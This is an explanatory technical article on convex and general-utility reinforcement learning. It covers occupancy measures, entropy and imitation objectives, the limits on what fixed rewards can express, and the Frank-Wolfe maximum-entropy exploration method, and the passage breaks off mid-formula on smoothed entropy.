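# Objectives nonlinear in state-occupancy measures and convex reinforcement learning

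## What is an occupancy measure, and which goals are nonlinear in it?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act by trial and error. In the standard setting, a designer assigns a numerical reward to every situation and action, and the agent looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Convex reinforcement learning changes only the goal. The designer scores the whole pattern of how often the agent visits each situation, and the score need not be a sum of rewards. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should explore three rooms as evenly as possible. No room is good or bad in itself, but time in a room is worth more if the robot has neglected that room so far.

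### Environments and policies

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution d₀ over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The standard problem also has a reward function r(s,a) and, usually, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives step t the weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

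A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state and possibly the time, and a stationary policy applies the same rule to the current state at every step. Any of these can be stochastic, assigning probabilities to actions, or deterministic, always picking one action in a given situation. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, describe these as nested classes, with stationary deterministic policies as the smallest. For a fixed reward, this smallest class always contains an optimal policy.

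### The occupancy measure

The discounted occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),  t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to one (some authors leave it out). There is a concrete way to read the formula. Suppose that after every step the run ends with probability 1 − γ. Then d(s,a) is the chance that the last step finds the agent in state s taking action a. Summing over actions gives the state occupancy d(s). The average occupancy measure drops the discount and takes the long-run share of time:

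d(s,a) = lim (1/T) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),  t = 0, …, T − 1, as T → ∞.

In a finite environment this limit exists for every stationary policy, though some history-dependent policies have no limit.

*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) includes a small environment where occupancies are easy to compute. The agent goes left or right from the start state and then stays on that side. Let p be the probability of going left and let γ = 0.9. The start state has occupancy 0.1 because the agent is there only at step 0, and the left and right sides share the rest, so the state occupancy is (0.1, 0.9p, 0.9(1 − p)). These values are averages over runs, so with p = 0.5 each side has occupancy 0.45, even though every run stays on one side after step 0.

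Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* derive this in a few lines. Start from the expected discounted sum of rewards. Write the reward at step t as a sum over all pairs (s,a) of r(s,a) times an indicator, which equals 1 if the agent is at that pair and 0 otherwise. Move the sum over pairs to the outside. The expectation of an indicator is a probability, so what multiplies r(s,a) is the discounted sum of visit probabilities, and after scaling by 1 − γ that is d(s,a). Hence

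J = Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) d(s,a) = ⟨r, d⟩.

The only step that needs justification is swapping the expectation with an infinite sum, which is valid because rewards are bounded and discounted. In the two-branch example, a reward of 1 on the left and 0 elsewhere gives J = 0.9p.

### Which occupancy measures an agent can produce

Visits have to balance. An agent is in a state either because it started there or because it came from somewhere, and the discounted form of that bookkeeping is

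Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σₓ,ᵤ P(s | x,u) d(x,u)  for every state s,

together with d(s,a) ≥ 0. The last sum counts arrivals from every state x under every action u. For the average measure the starting term and the discount disappear, leaving visits equal to arrivals, with the extra condition that all entries sum to one. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, give both versions. Linear equations and inequalities like these cut out a polytope, a convex body with flat faces and finitely many corners, and stationary deterministic policies produce the corners. There can be an enormous number of such policies: 20 states with 4 actions each allow about a trillion. Yet 20 flow equations, plus the sign conditions, describe the whole set.

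For the left branch, the flow equation is d(left) = 0.9 × (0.1p + d(left)), which gives d(left) = 0.9p, as before. In terms of states, the occupancy polytope is the line segment from (0.1, 0.9, 0), where the policy always goes left, to (0.1, 0, 0.9), where it always goes right.

Going back from an occupancy measure to a policy takes one division:

π(a | s) = d(s,a) / Σᵤ d(s,u).

In a state that is never visited, the policy can choose any action. This formula also explains why history-dependent policies achieve no discounted occupancy measures beyond those of stationary policies. The occupancy measure d of any history-dependent policy satisfies the flow equations, because they depend only on the environment's transitions. The division above turns d into a stationary policy π. Substituting π into the flow equations gives a linear system for the state occupancy alone, which has exactly one solution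 when γ < 1. The state occupancies of both policies solve this system, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) treats the same question for more complicated policies used in practice, such as ensembles and policies that change while the agent is learning.

A different starting distribution may require a different matching stationary policy. Policies with the same occupancy can also behave differently. In an environment with one state and two actions, an agent could choose an action by tossing a coin once and repeat it forever, or toss the coin again at every step. Both policies give each action an occupancy of 0.5, but only the second can mix the two actions within a run.

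In the long-run average case, stationary policies again reach the whole polytope if the environment is unichain, meaning that every stationary deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. Otherwise they may not. For example, suppose there are two rooms, and an agent in either one can stay or move to the other. Spending half of all time staying in the first room and half staying in the second satisfies the average flow equations. No stationary policy achieves this, because it would need zero probability of moving in both rooms and so would never leave the room where it starts. A stationary policy can come arbitrarily close by moving very rarely, and a time-dependent policy can achieve it exactly by staying for longer and longer spells. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove that for a class of environments that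 includes this one, stationary policies miss only some boundary points of the polytope. The set they reach can still be nonconvex.

### Linear, concave and general utilities

A utility F assigns a number to each occupancy measure, and the agent's problem is to maximise F(d) over the occupancy polytope. If F(d) = ⟨r, d⟩ for some fixed r, the utility is linear and the problem is standard reinforcement learning. F is concave if, for any two occupancy measures d₁ and d₂ and any weight w between 0 and 1,

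F(w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂) ≥ w F(d₁) + (1 − w) F(d₂).

In words, a blend of two patterns of visits scores at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores. Linear utilities meet this condition with equality. Maximising a concave F over the polytope is called convex reinforcement learning or concave-utility reinforcement learning. The word "convex" comes from papers that minimise the convex cost f = −F. General-utility reinforcement learning allows any differentiable F, concave or not. Zahavy and colleagues place skill discovery, in which several policies should visit different states from one another, outside the concave class.

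### The main nonlinear goals

Even exploration is the goal that Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, made central. They maximise the state entropy

H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) ln d(s).

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if one state gets all the visits and ln n if n states share them equally. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the two-branch example, state entropy is about 0.949 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.325 at p = 0 or p = 1. It can't reach the three-state maximum, ln 3 ≈ 1.099, because the start state's occupancy is always 0.1. One could also use the entropy over state-action pairs, but Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, consider this less natural for exploration, where the aim is usually to see every state, whichever actions led there. They also note that a designer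 can add a weighted entropy term to an ordinary reward to trade exploration off against the task.

A second family asks the agent to match a target distribution q. The standard yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(d ‖ q) = Σₛ d(s) ln( d(s) / q(s) ),

which is zero only if d equals q and grows as d puts weight where q has little. The utility is F(d) = −KL(d ‖ q). If q is uniform over n states, KL(d ‖ q) is ln n − H(d), so maximising entropy is a special case. The order of the arguments matters. Hazan and colleagues also consider minimising KL(q ‖ d), which becomes infinite as soon as the agent never reaches a state that q includes. They suggest that with a uniform q this may push harder towards full coverage than entropy does.

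Imitation learning uses the same formulas with an expert's occupancy measure, d_E, as the target, usually over state-action pairs. If an expert in the two-branch example goes left 70% of the time, both −KL and the negative squared distance, F(d) = −‖d − d_E‖², peak at p = 0.7. According to Geist and colleagues, the practical difference between imitation and matching a chosen target is that an imitator typically sees only samples of the expert's behaviour, while a designer can write the target down.

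Then there are goals that combine several returns. Given K reward functions, let

F(d) = g(⟨r₁, d⟩, …, ⟨r_K, d⟩)

with g concave. Each return is linear in d, so F is concave too. Taking g to be the minimum protects whichever objective is doing worst. Suppose one party in the example earns 1 per visit on the left and another earns 1 per visit on the right. The smaller of their returns is 0.9 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest, at 0.45, for p = 0.5.

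Safety limits enter as penalties. In a constrained Markov decision process the agent maximises ⟨r, d⟩ while keeping an expected cost ⟨c, d⟩ at or below a limit C. This problem is still linear, and the limit merely slices off part of the polytope. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give the relaxed form

F(d) = ⟨r, d⟩ − β · h(⟨c, d⟩ − C),

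where h is a convex penalty and β sets its strength. Let visits to the left branch earn 1 and also cost 1, with a limit of 0.6, and let h charge only for the excess over the limit. For any β above 1 the best policy goes left with probability 2/3, right up to the limit.

The same template covers less familiar goals. Zhang and colleagues include one for exploration, in which each state-action pair has a feature vector and the agent maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix, so that it explores every direction in feature space. For offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset, Geist and colleagues propose subtracting from the return a penalty for visiting states in proportions unlike those in the data. Some goals in this section need their own methods because no fixed reward has the same optimal policies.

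### Why Bellman's equation fails

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rest on the value function v(s), the expected return from state s onwards. It satisfies Bellman's equation,

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) v(s′) ].

Dynamic programming uses this recursion to compute each state's value from the values of its successor states, then picks the best action in each state separately. This works because reward adds up over time, so what the agent does elsewhere doesn't affect the value of continuing from s. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes the requirement as a "recursively separable" objective and observes that applying a nonlinear function after the sum over time generally breaks it. F(d) has this form because the summing and averaging happen inside d, before F is applied.

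In the two-branch example, the value of going left under state entropy depends on p, because the slope of H in p is 0.9 ln((1 − p)/p). At p = 0.2, a small shift towards the left raises entropy at a rate of about 1.25 nats per unit of p, while at p = 0.8 the same shift lowers it at the same rate.

A slightly bigger environment shows how choices in different states depend on each other. Hazan and colleagues use six states and two actions, which one can picture as a start state leading to two middle states, and three end states A, B and C where the agent stays. The left middle state leads to A or B, and the right one to B or C. Suppose γ is close to 1, so that nearly all the weight falls on the end states, and the agent goes to each middle state half the time. If it always goes from the left middle state to A, then at the right one it should choose B and C with equal probability. If it always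 goes from the left to B, then at the right it should always choose C. The best action in one middle state thus depends on the policy in the other, even though no run passes through both. A backward recursion that chooses the action in each state separately cannot represent this dependence.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that for general utilities the value function is not well defined, which rules out temporal-difference learning and Q-learning, two standard ways of estimating values from experience. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) agree that Q-learning does not work without modification, but argue that deep actor-critic methods, which improve a neural-network policy in small steps, need only a local linear approximation of F. That seems right, though it guarantees a local optimum at most.

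### Concave in the occupancy, not in the policy

Small steps would be safe if F were concave in the policy itself. Hazan and colleagues prove in their Lemma 3.1 that state entropy is not, and the six-state environment is their counterexample. Here are numbers that produce the effect:

| Policy | Start: go left | Left middle: go to A | Right middle: go to B | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
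| π₁ | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| π₂ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Average of the two rules | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 |

In the limit of γ → 1, π₁ and π₂ both visit the three states equally often, so the entropy of their state visits is ln 3 ≈ 1.099. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy whose state-visit entropy is about 1.082. This entropy is therefore not concave in the policy, since concavity would require a value of at least 1.099.

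The problem comes from averaging action probabilities, not from the entropy function. The chance of ending in A is the product of two action probabilities, and the average of two products generally differs from the product of the averages. Averaging the occupancy measures avoids this. A mixture policy, which tosses a coin at the start and then follows π₁ or π₂ throughout, keeps the visits uniform. The stationary policy with the same occupancy goes from the left middle state to A with probability 2/3, rather than the 3/4 obtained by averaging action probabilities, because the division formula weights each policy's choice by how often that policy visits the state. The problem doesn't arise in the two-branch example because there is only one decision, so the occupancy is linear in p.

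Standard reinforcement learning has the same problem because, as Geist and colleagues point out, return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. When F is concave, one can avoid this by maximising F(d) over d, subject to the flow equations. Any local maximum is then global, and the division formula turns the solution into a policy. A general-purpose convex solver can solve the maximisation problem directly for a small environment with known transition probabilities. Hazan and colleagues note that in other environments, the state space may be far too large to list, as in chess or Go, or the agent may not know the transition probabilities.

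## Why can no fixed reward express some of these goals?

A fixed reward assigns each state-action pair one number that never changes during learning. If a fixed reward had the same best policies as a nonlinear goal, a designer could use it with any standard algorithm. Such a reward exists for some goals, but not for all. Zahavy and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that there is an environment and a convex cost for which no fixed reward has the same set of optimal occupancy measures.

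### The argument from stochastic optima

Every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, because return is linear in the occupancy measure and so reaches its maximum at some corner of the occupancy polytope, where the deterministic policies lie. But some utilities have only stochastic optimal policies. Zahavy and colleagues give the example of state entropy, since an agent often has to randomise to spread its visits across states. No fixed reward therefore has the same set of optimal policies as such a utility.

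In the two-branch example the proof takes a few lines. Let the designer attach any numbers to the two actions at the start and to the two sides. The return is then

J(p) = c + m·p,

where c doesn't depend on p and

m = 0.1 × (reward for choosing left − reward for choosing right) + 0.9 × (reward per step on the left − reward per step on the right).

The optimal set is {1} if m is positive, {0} if m is negative, and the whole interval [0, 1] if m is zero. None of these is {0.5}, the optimal set for state entropy. A different discount factor changes the weights 0.1 and 0.9, but J is still a straight line.

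The same reasoning gives an exact condition for any finite environment. The optimal occupancy measures of a fixed reward always form a face of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge, a larger flat side, or the whole polytope. Every face is also the optimal set of some reward. So a goal shares its optimal set with a fixed reward exactly when the goal's optimal occupancy measures form a face. Whether maximizing entropy meets this condition depends on the environment. For example, if the transitions move the agent round a ring of states whatever it does, all policies have the same state entropy, and a reward of zero everywhere has the right optimal set.

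### Three meanings of "express"

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward as notation whose meaning is a preference over policies. Whether a reward expresses a goal then depends on how much of the goal's preference it must reproduce. The strictest requirement is that the reward rank all policies as the goal does. Lemma 1 uses a weaker requirement, that the reward have the same optimal set as the goal. A still weaker requirement is that the goal's optimum be one of the reward's optima.

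The weakest requirement is almost empty, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. A more informative reward also meets it. The shadow reward is the gradient of F at the agent's current occupancy measure, used as a reward. Suppose F is concave and differentiable at its optimum d\*. Then no move within the polytope can increase F to first order:

⟨∇F(d\*), d − d\*⟩ ≤ 0  for every occupancy measure d.

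Rearranged, this becomes ⟨∇F(d\*), d⟩ ≤ ⟨∇F(d\*), d\*⟩, so d\* earns the highest possible return when ∇F(d\*) is the reward.

For state entropy, the shadow reward in state s is −ln d(s) − 1. At p = 0.5 that is about 1.30 for the start state and −0.20 for each side. If these rewards are held fixed, every p is optimal because both sides have the same reward. An agent that always goes left therefore maximizes the reward but has the lowest possible state entropy. This is why Zahavy and colleagues warn that finding the right reward at the optimum does not, in general, recover the optimal occupancy measure.

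A more demanding requirement is that a reward rank all policies as the goal does, and a reward can fail this even if it has the right optimal set. If we add a third branch, straight ahead, to the example, the goal could be to imitate an expert who always goes left, with policies scored by the negative squared distance between their occupancy measure and the expert's. A reward of 1 per step on the left has exactly the same optimal set as this goal. But under the goal, always going straight and always going right each score −1.62, while tossing a coin to choose between them scores −1.215, which is better. No fixed reward can reproduce this ranking, because a reward that gives two policies equal returns must give a mixture of them the same return too.

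| Goal | Some fixed reward has the goal's optimum among its optima | Same optimal set | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| State entropy, two branches | Yes | No | No |
| Go left at least half the time, F = min(p, 0.5) | Yes | No | No |
| Imitate an expert who always goes left, three branches | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logarithm of a positive expected return, F = ln⟨r, d⟩ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

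A fixed reward can express some goals even when F is nonlinear. In the last row, for example, F ranks policies exactly as r does because the logarithm is increasing. In general, a fixed reward reproduces a goal's ranking if and only if F is an increasing function of some linear function of the occupancy measure.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue for judging a reward by how it ranks all policies. They point out that a reward could express any task if a task were a single stationary deterministic policy. The designer could give a reward of 1 for that policy's action in each state and 0 for any other action. But in a complex environment a learner seldom finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies it finds. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement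 Learning*, use the same standard to compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. The standard is reasonable for practical training, but it makes inexpressibility easier to prove, and a proof that no reward produces the right ranking doesn't show that no reward produces the right optimal policies.

### Sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some goals are inexpressible even when only deterministic policies are considered. A designer can describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a given length). In the paper's main definition, a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set is optimal from the start state and all others earn less. For each kind of description, the paper gives an environment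 and a task that no fixed reward can express there.

Their central example has two states and two actions, a and b. The agent should take a in one state and b in the other, and either way round will do. For two-step trajectories, the proof is a matter of addition. Write r₀ for the rewards in the first state and r₁ for those in the second. The two acceptable trajectories together earn

[r₀(a) + γ r₁(b)] + [r₀(b) + γ r₁(a)],

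and the two unacceptable ones, a twice or b twice, together earn

[r₀(a) + γ r₁(a)] + [r₀(b) + γ r₁(b)].

The totals are equal, so the acceptable trajectories can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. For policies, a fixed reward determines which actions are optimal in each state separately. If both acceptable policies are optimal, so is every combination of their actions, including the two that the designer wanted to exclude. Abel and colleagues add that no change to the discount factor or the transitions would let a fixed reward express this task. A more familiar version is a grid in which the agent may go in any direction as long as it never turns, and the state records only its position.

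In a second counterexample, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both have the same occupancy measure, so neither a fixed reward nor a utility F can separate them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) compares policies by the outcomes they produce, and on that view neither policy is better than the other.

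Suppose that in the two-action task the agent alternates between the two states regardless of its actions, and let x and y be its probabilities of choosing b in each. The policies then form a square, with the acceptable ones at two opposite corners and the unacceptable ones at the other two. A fixed reward would have to separate the two pairs with a straight line, which is impossible because the diagonals cross. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves the general result for finite sets of policies. Some fixed reward gives every acceptable policy a return above a threshold and every unacceptable policy a return below it if and only if no weighted average of acceptable occupancy measures equals a weighted average of unacceptable ones.

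That threshold test is looser than Abel and colleagues' main definition. Suppose the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes b in both states. A lower reward for b than for a ranks that policy last, which satisfies Miura's test. But the main definition requires the three acceptable policies to be optimal, and any reward that makes them optimal makes the fourth optimal too.

Several rewards, each with its own minimum return, can express more goals than a single reward can. Miura's solution to the two-action task, with γ = 0.9, gives action b a value of 1 on one reward and −1 on another. It requires returns of at least 2 and −8, respectively, so the discounted number of times the agent chooses b must lie between 2 and 8. Always choosing b gives 10, never choosing it gives 0, and in the alternating environment each acceptable policy gives about 5. Miura proves that this approach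 works for every acceptable set of deterministic policies, provided that no unacceptable policy shares an occupancy measure with an acceptable one. It works because deterministic policies lie at corners, and a corner is never a blend of other points. A single concave utility can also separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. Here F = −(x + y − 1)² is highest at the two acceptable corners and lower at the others, although it is equally high at blends such as x = y = 0.5.

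Abel and colleagues give a way to check whether any reward can express a given set of acceptable policies. They compute the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies and of their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. A linear program then looks for a reward that gives the acceptable policies equal returns and makes those returns exceed the neighbours' by the widest margin. If the best margin is zero, no reward expresses the set. Checking the neighbours is enough because any chain of one-action improvements from an unacceptable policy to the optimum has to pass through one of them. Abel and colleagues ran the check in small environments, most with four states and three actions, on 200 random acceptable sets per setting. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable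 policies became less alike. Random sets are not the tasks people actually want, so the exact fractions mean little, but the failures are not confined to contrived cases.

### Several objectives, and attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate start instead from goals that people do want. Their multi-objective setting has k fixed rewards with expected returns J₁, …, J_k, and a rule that ranks policies using only those returns. They prove (Theorem 1) that a single fixed reward can reproduce this ranking if and only if some weighted sum w₁J₁ + … + w_kJ_k ranks the policies the same way.

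If the rule ranks policies by a weighted sum of the J's, the same weighted sum of the rewards is a single reward with that return. Conversely, suppose a reward r reproduces the rule's ranking. Two policies with the same k returns tie under the rule, so they must have the same return under r. The return under r therefore depends only on the J's, and because all these returns are linear in the occupancy measure, it must be a weighted sum of the J's plus a constant. Skalse and Abate compare the result to Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on a group's preferences.

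The condition excludes most of the usual rules. Maximising the smallest return fails the condition unless the same return is always the smallest or tied for smallest. In the two-branch example, with one party rewarded on the left and the other on the right, that rule ranks p = 0.5 above every other value. Maximising J₂ once J₁ has reached a required minimum also fails, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the minimum.

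In the two-branch example, the agent needs to choose a branch at random. Skalse and Abate suggest, as an intuition for the first of these failures, that the agent may need to remember how much of each reward it has collected. Memory can't explain the failure for discounted expected returns, because a stationary policy can produce any occupancy measure that a history-dependent one can. It would matter if the rule took the smaller return within each run.

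A lexicographic rule, which improves J₁ first and uses J₂ only to break ties, is a milder case because a fixed reward can match its optimal policies but usually not its full ranking. No fixed reward reproduces the ranking unless the two rewards rank policies identically or in exact reverse, or one of them is indifferent between all policies. In any finite environment, however, J₁ + εJ₂ has the same optimal set as the rule once ε is small enough for that environment, because the polytope has finitely many corners. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which preferences need a two-dimensional reward of this lexicographic kind. They also show that its optimal policies keep many desirable properties of ordinary optimal policies, unlike those of constrained problems.

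Risk aversion instead applies a curve to the return G of each run before averaging. Theorem 2 of Skalse and Abate shows that if two fixed rewards rank all trajectories the same way and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, their returns must satisfy G₁ = bG₂ + a with b positive. A designer can always make such a change by multiplying every reward by b and adding a(1 − γ) at each step. Because no other change is possible, a fixed reward cannot reproduce the logarithmic, exponential and quadratic curves that economists use for risk aversion.

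"All trajectories" is a strong condition because it includes sequences that the environment never produces. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer can make the returns follow any curve if the environment is a tree, with only one path to each state, and rewards stop at the ends of the branches. They set this case aside because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would be wrong in any other. Those reasons are fair, but they limit Theorem 2 to rewards that must work across environments. Lemma 1 is stronger in this respect because even a designer who knows the two-branch environment completely cannot find a reward for state entropy.

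According to Skalse and Abate, the task "always be able to return to the start" has a suitable fixed reward in each environment, but no single reward works in all of them, because whether a state is a dead end depends on the transitions. Abel and colleagues likewise prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately without any single reward expressing it in all of them.

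### What a stochastic optimum is evidence of

By the inference behind Lemma 1, if every optimal policy for a goal is stochastic, no fixed reward has the same optimal set. But a deterministic optimal policy doesn't guarantee that some fixed reward has the same optimal set. For example, every p from 0.5 to 1 meets the goal of going left at least half the time. Always going left is therefore optimal, but no fixed reward has [0.5, 1] as its optimal set. The three-branch imitation goal has a unique deterministic optimum, but no fixed reward reproduces its ranking.

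A constraint can also make the best policy random, even when the objective is linear. In the earlier example of a safety limit, each visit to the left earns 1 and counts 1 towards the limit. The limit creates a new endpoint at p = 2/3, and a reward of 1 on the left makes that endpoint the unique best policy among those permitted. But a fixed reward can't enforce the limit. If the designer subtracts a penalty λ for each visit to the left, the agent always goes left when λ is below 1, always goes right when λ is above 1, and is indifferent when λ = 1.

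Hidden state can also create a need to randomise, even when the reward is ordinary. Imagine a corridor of three cells with a goal in the middle. The agent starts at either end with equal probability, and the two ends look the same to it. If it has no memory, a deterministic rule such as "go right" reaches the goal from one end but leaves it against the wall at the other. Choosing a direction at random on each step eventually gets it to the goal from both. A deterministic policy that goes right from one end and left from the other would also work, but the agent can't carry it out because it can't tell the ends apart. A sensor or a little memory would remove the need to randomise.

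A stochastic optimal policy is evidence against a fixed reward only if the agent observes the state and can choose any policy, and no deterministic policy does equally well. Even then, the nonlinearity may come from outside the task, as it does when a training method adds a bonus for random action choices.

### Does a richer state restore a reward?

A fixed reward can express some of these tasks if the state description includes more information. In the two-action task, if the state records which action the agent took first, a reward for choosing the other action in the second state expresses the goal. In the grid, the state needs to include the agent's last direction as well as its position. Abel and colleagues, however, take the states as given, and argue that rewards defined on whole histories are a doubtful target for learning because the number of histories grows so fast with their length.

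How much the state must expand depends on how much of the past the goal needs. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), naively expanding the state to include histories of length H can produce up to (|S| + |A|)ᴴ states, or about 63 trillion with 20 states, 4 actions and ten steps. But combining objectives with different discount rates, the problem in that paper, requires adding only one number per objective.

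Expanding the state also requires knowing what to record. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) notes that designers usually expand it in advance, using complete knowledge of the environment and the reward, which a learning agent lacks. The paper's algorithms instead learn a small automaton that tracks the relevant history, and add the automaton's current state to the environment's state. The difficulty is worse for a researcher inferring an unknown reward from someone's behaviour. According to *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the expanded state would then have to contain the entire sequence of past states and actions. Even with a known reward, the number of possible running totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

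For state entropy in the two-branch example, adding history to the state does not help. Only two runs are possible, left and right. If the designer gives them scores v_L and v_R, the expected score is p·v_L + (1 − p)·v_R, which is again linear in p. An even split between left and right is a property of many runs together, so scoring each run separately cannot capture it. Subramani and colleagues prove a similar result for a threshold goal, which asks for a particular trajectory with probability at least 0.5 and is indifferent to anything higher. No function that scores trajectories one at a time and averages the scores can express this goal. When the designer judges each run separately, however, adding history to the state does allow a reward to express the goal, as *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) shows.

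For an even split across runs, the state would have to include information about earlier runs, such as the share that went left. The reward for going left could then fall as that share rose.

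## How does the Frank-Wolfe method maximise the entropy of visited states?

No fixed reward expresses state entropy in the two-branch example, but a sequence of changing rewards can lead an agent to the optimum. The Frank-Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, produces such a sequence. To maximise a concave function over a convex set, it replaces the function with its tangent at the current point, finds the point in the set where the tangent is highest, and moves part of the way there. On the occupancy polytope, the slope of the tangent is the shadow reward, so finding the highest point is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Hazan and colleagues built their exploration algorithm, which later papers call MaxEnt, on this observation.

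### The algorithm

The agent keeps a mixture of policies, which at first contains a single arbitrary policy. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Estimate the state occupancy d_t of the current mixture, for instance by running it and counting visits.
2. Compute the shadow reward at that estimate. For entropy this is −ln d_t(s) − 1, so rarely visited states pay the most.
3. Hold this reward fixed and compute a best response with any standard algorithm.
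4. Add the best response to the mixture with weight η, and multiply all the older weights by 1 − η.

Mixing policies in this way averages their occupancy measures:

d_{t+1} = (1 − η) d_t + η d_new.

This is exactly the move that Frank-Wolfe needs. Averaging the action probabilities instead would not produce it, as the six-state environment showed.

Suppose the first policy in the two-branch example goes left with probability 0.8, which gives a state entropy of 0.775 nats. Suppose also that the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

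| p before | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Policy added | Weight | p after | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.67 | 0.71 | always right | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.931 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | −0.38 | always left | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.931 |
| 0.6 | −0.38 | 0.02 | always right | 1/4 | 0.45 | 0.944 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.30 | always left | 1/5 | 0.56 | 0.942 |

The maximum is 0.949, so the mixture is already close. But every policy that the algorithm adds is deterministic and has an entropy of 0.325, the lowest possible. Keeping only the latest policy, as is common in reinforcement learning, would therefore leave the agent with the worst available behaviour. With these weights, the final mixture gives each of its five policies a probability of 1/5. In a small environment, the division formula turns the mixture into one stationary policy, which goes left with probability (0.8 + 0 +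 1 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.56. In a large environment, the agent may have to store every policy.

The last step lowers entropy slightly because it overshoots. Shrinking weights reduce the overshoots toward zero, whereas with a constant weight of 0.1, p would end up alternating between about 0.474 and 0.526.

### Why the gap shrinks

Let G_t = F(d\*) − F(d_t) be the mixture's shortfall from the best occupancy measure d\*. Suppose that F is concave and β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β. The tangent then overestimates F by at most β/2 times the squared distance moved. Two probability distributions have a squared distance of at most 2, so

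F(d_{t+1}) ≥ F(d_t) + η⟨∇F(d_t), d_new − d_t⟩ − βη².

The best response earns at least as much as d\* under the reward ∇F(d_t), so putting d\* in place of d_new can only lower the right-hand side. Concavity adds that the tangent at d_t lies above F, which gives ⟨∇F(d_t), d\* − d_t⟩ ≥ G_t. Together these yield the one-step inequality

G_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η) G_t + βη².

Each iteration removes a fraction η of the gap and adds at most βη² for overshooting. Hazan and colleagues also allow for errors. If the occupancy estimate is off by at most ε₀ in any state, and the best response falls short of the optimal return by at most ε₁, the right-hand side grows by 2ηβε₀ + ηε₁. Applying the inequality T times gives

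G_T ≤ B e^(−ηT) + βη + 2βε₀ + ε₁,

where B bounds the initial gap. To get within ε of the optimum, they set η and ε₀ to 0.1ε/β and ε₁ to 0.1ε. The last three terms then add up to 0.4ε, and the first falls to 0.1ε after

T = (10β/ε) ln(10B/ε)

iterations. The logarithm is a consequence of the constant weight. With weights 2/(t + 2), the error-free inequality gives G_t ≤ 4β/(t + 2) by induction.

### Smoothing the entropy

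The number of states does not appear explicitly in this bound, but for entropy it affects the bound through β. The second derivative of entropy with respect to d(s) is −1/d(s), which is unbounded as d(s) approaches zero, so entropy is not β-smooth for any β. The reward is also unbounded. If the first policy in the two-branch example always goes left, the right side has zero occupancy and an infinite reward.

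Hazan and colleagues therefore maximise a smoothed version,

H_σ(d) = −Σₛ d(s) ln(d(s) + σ),

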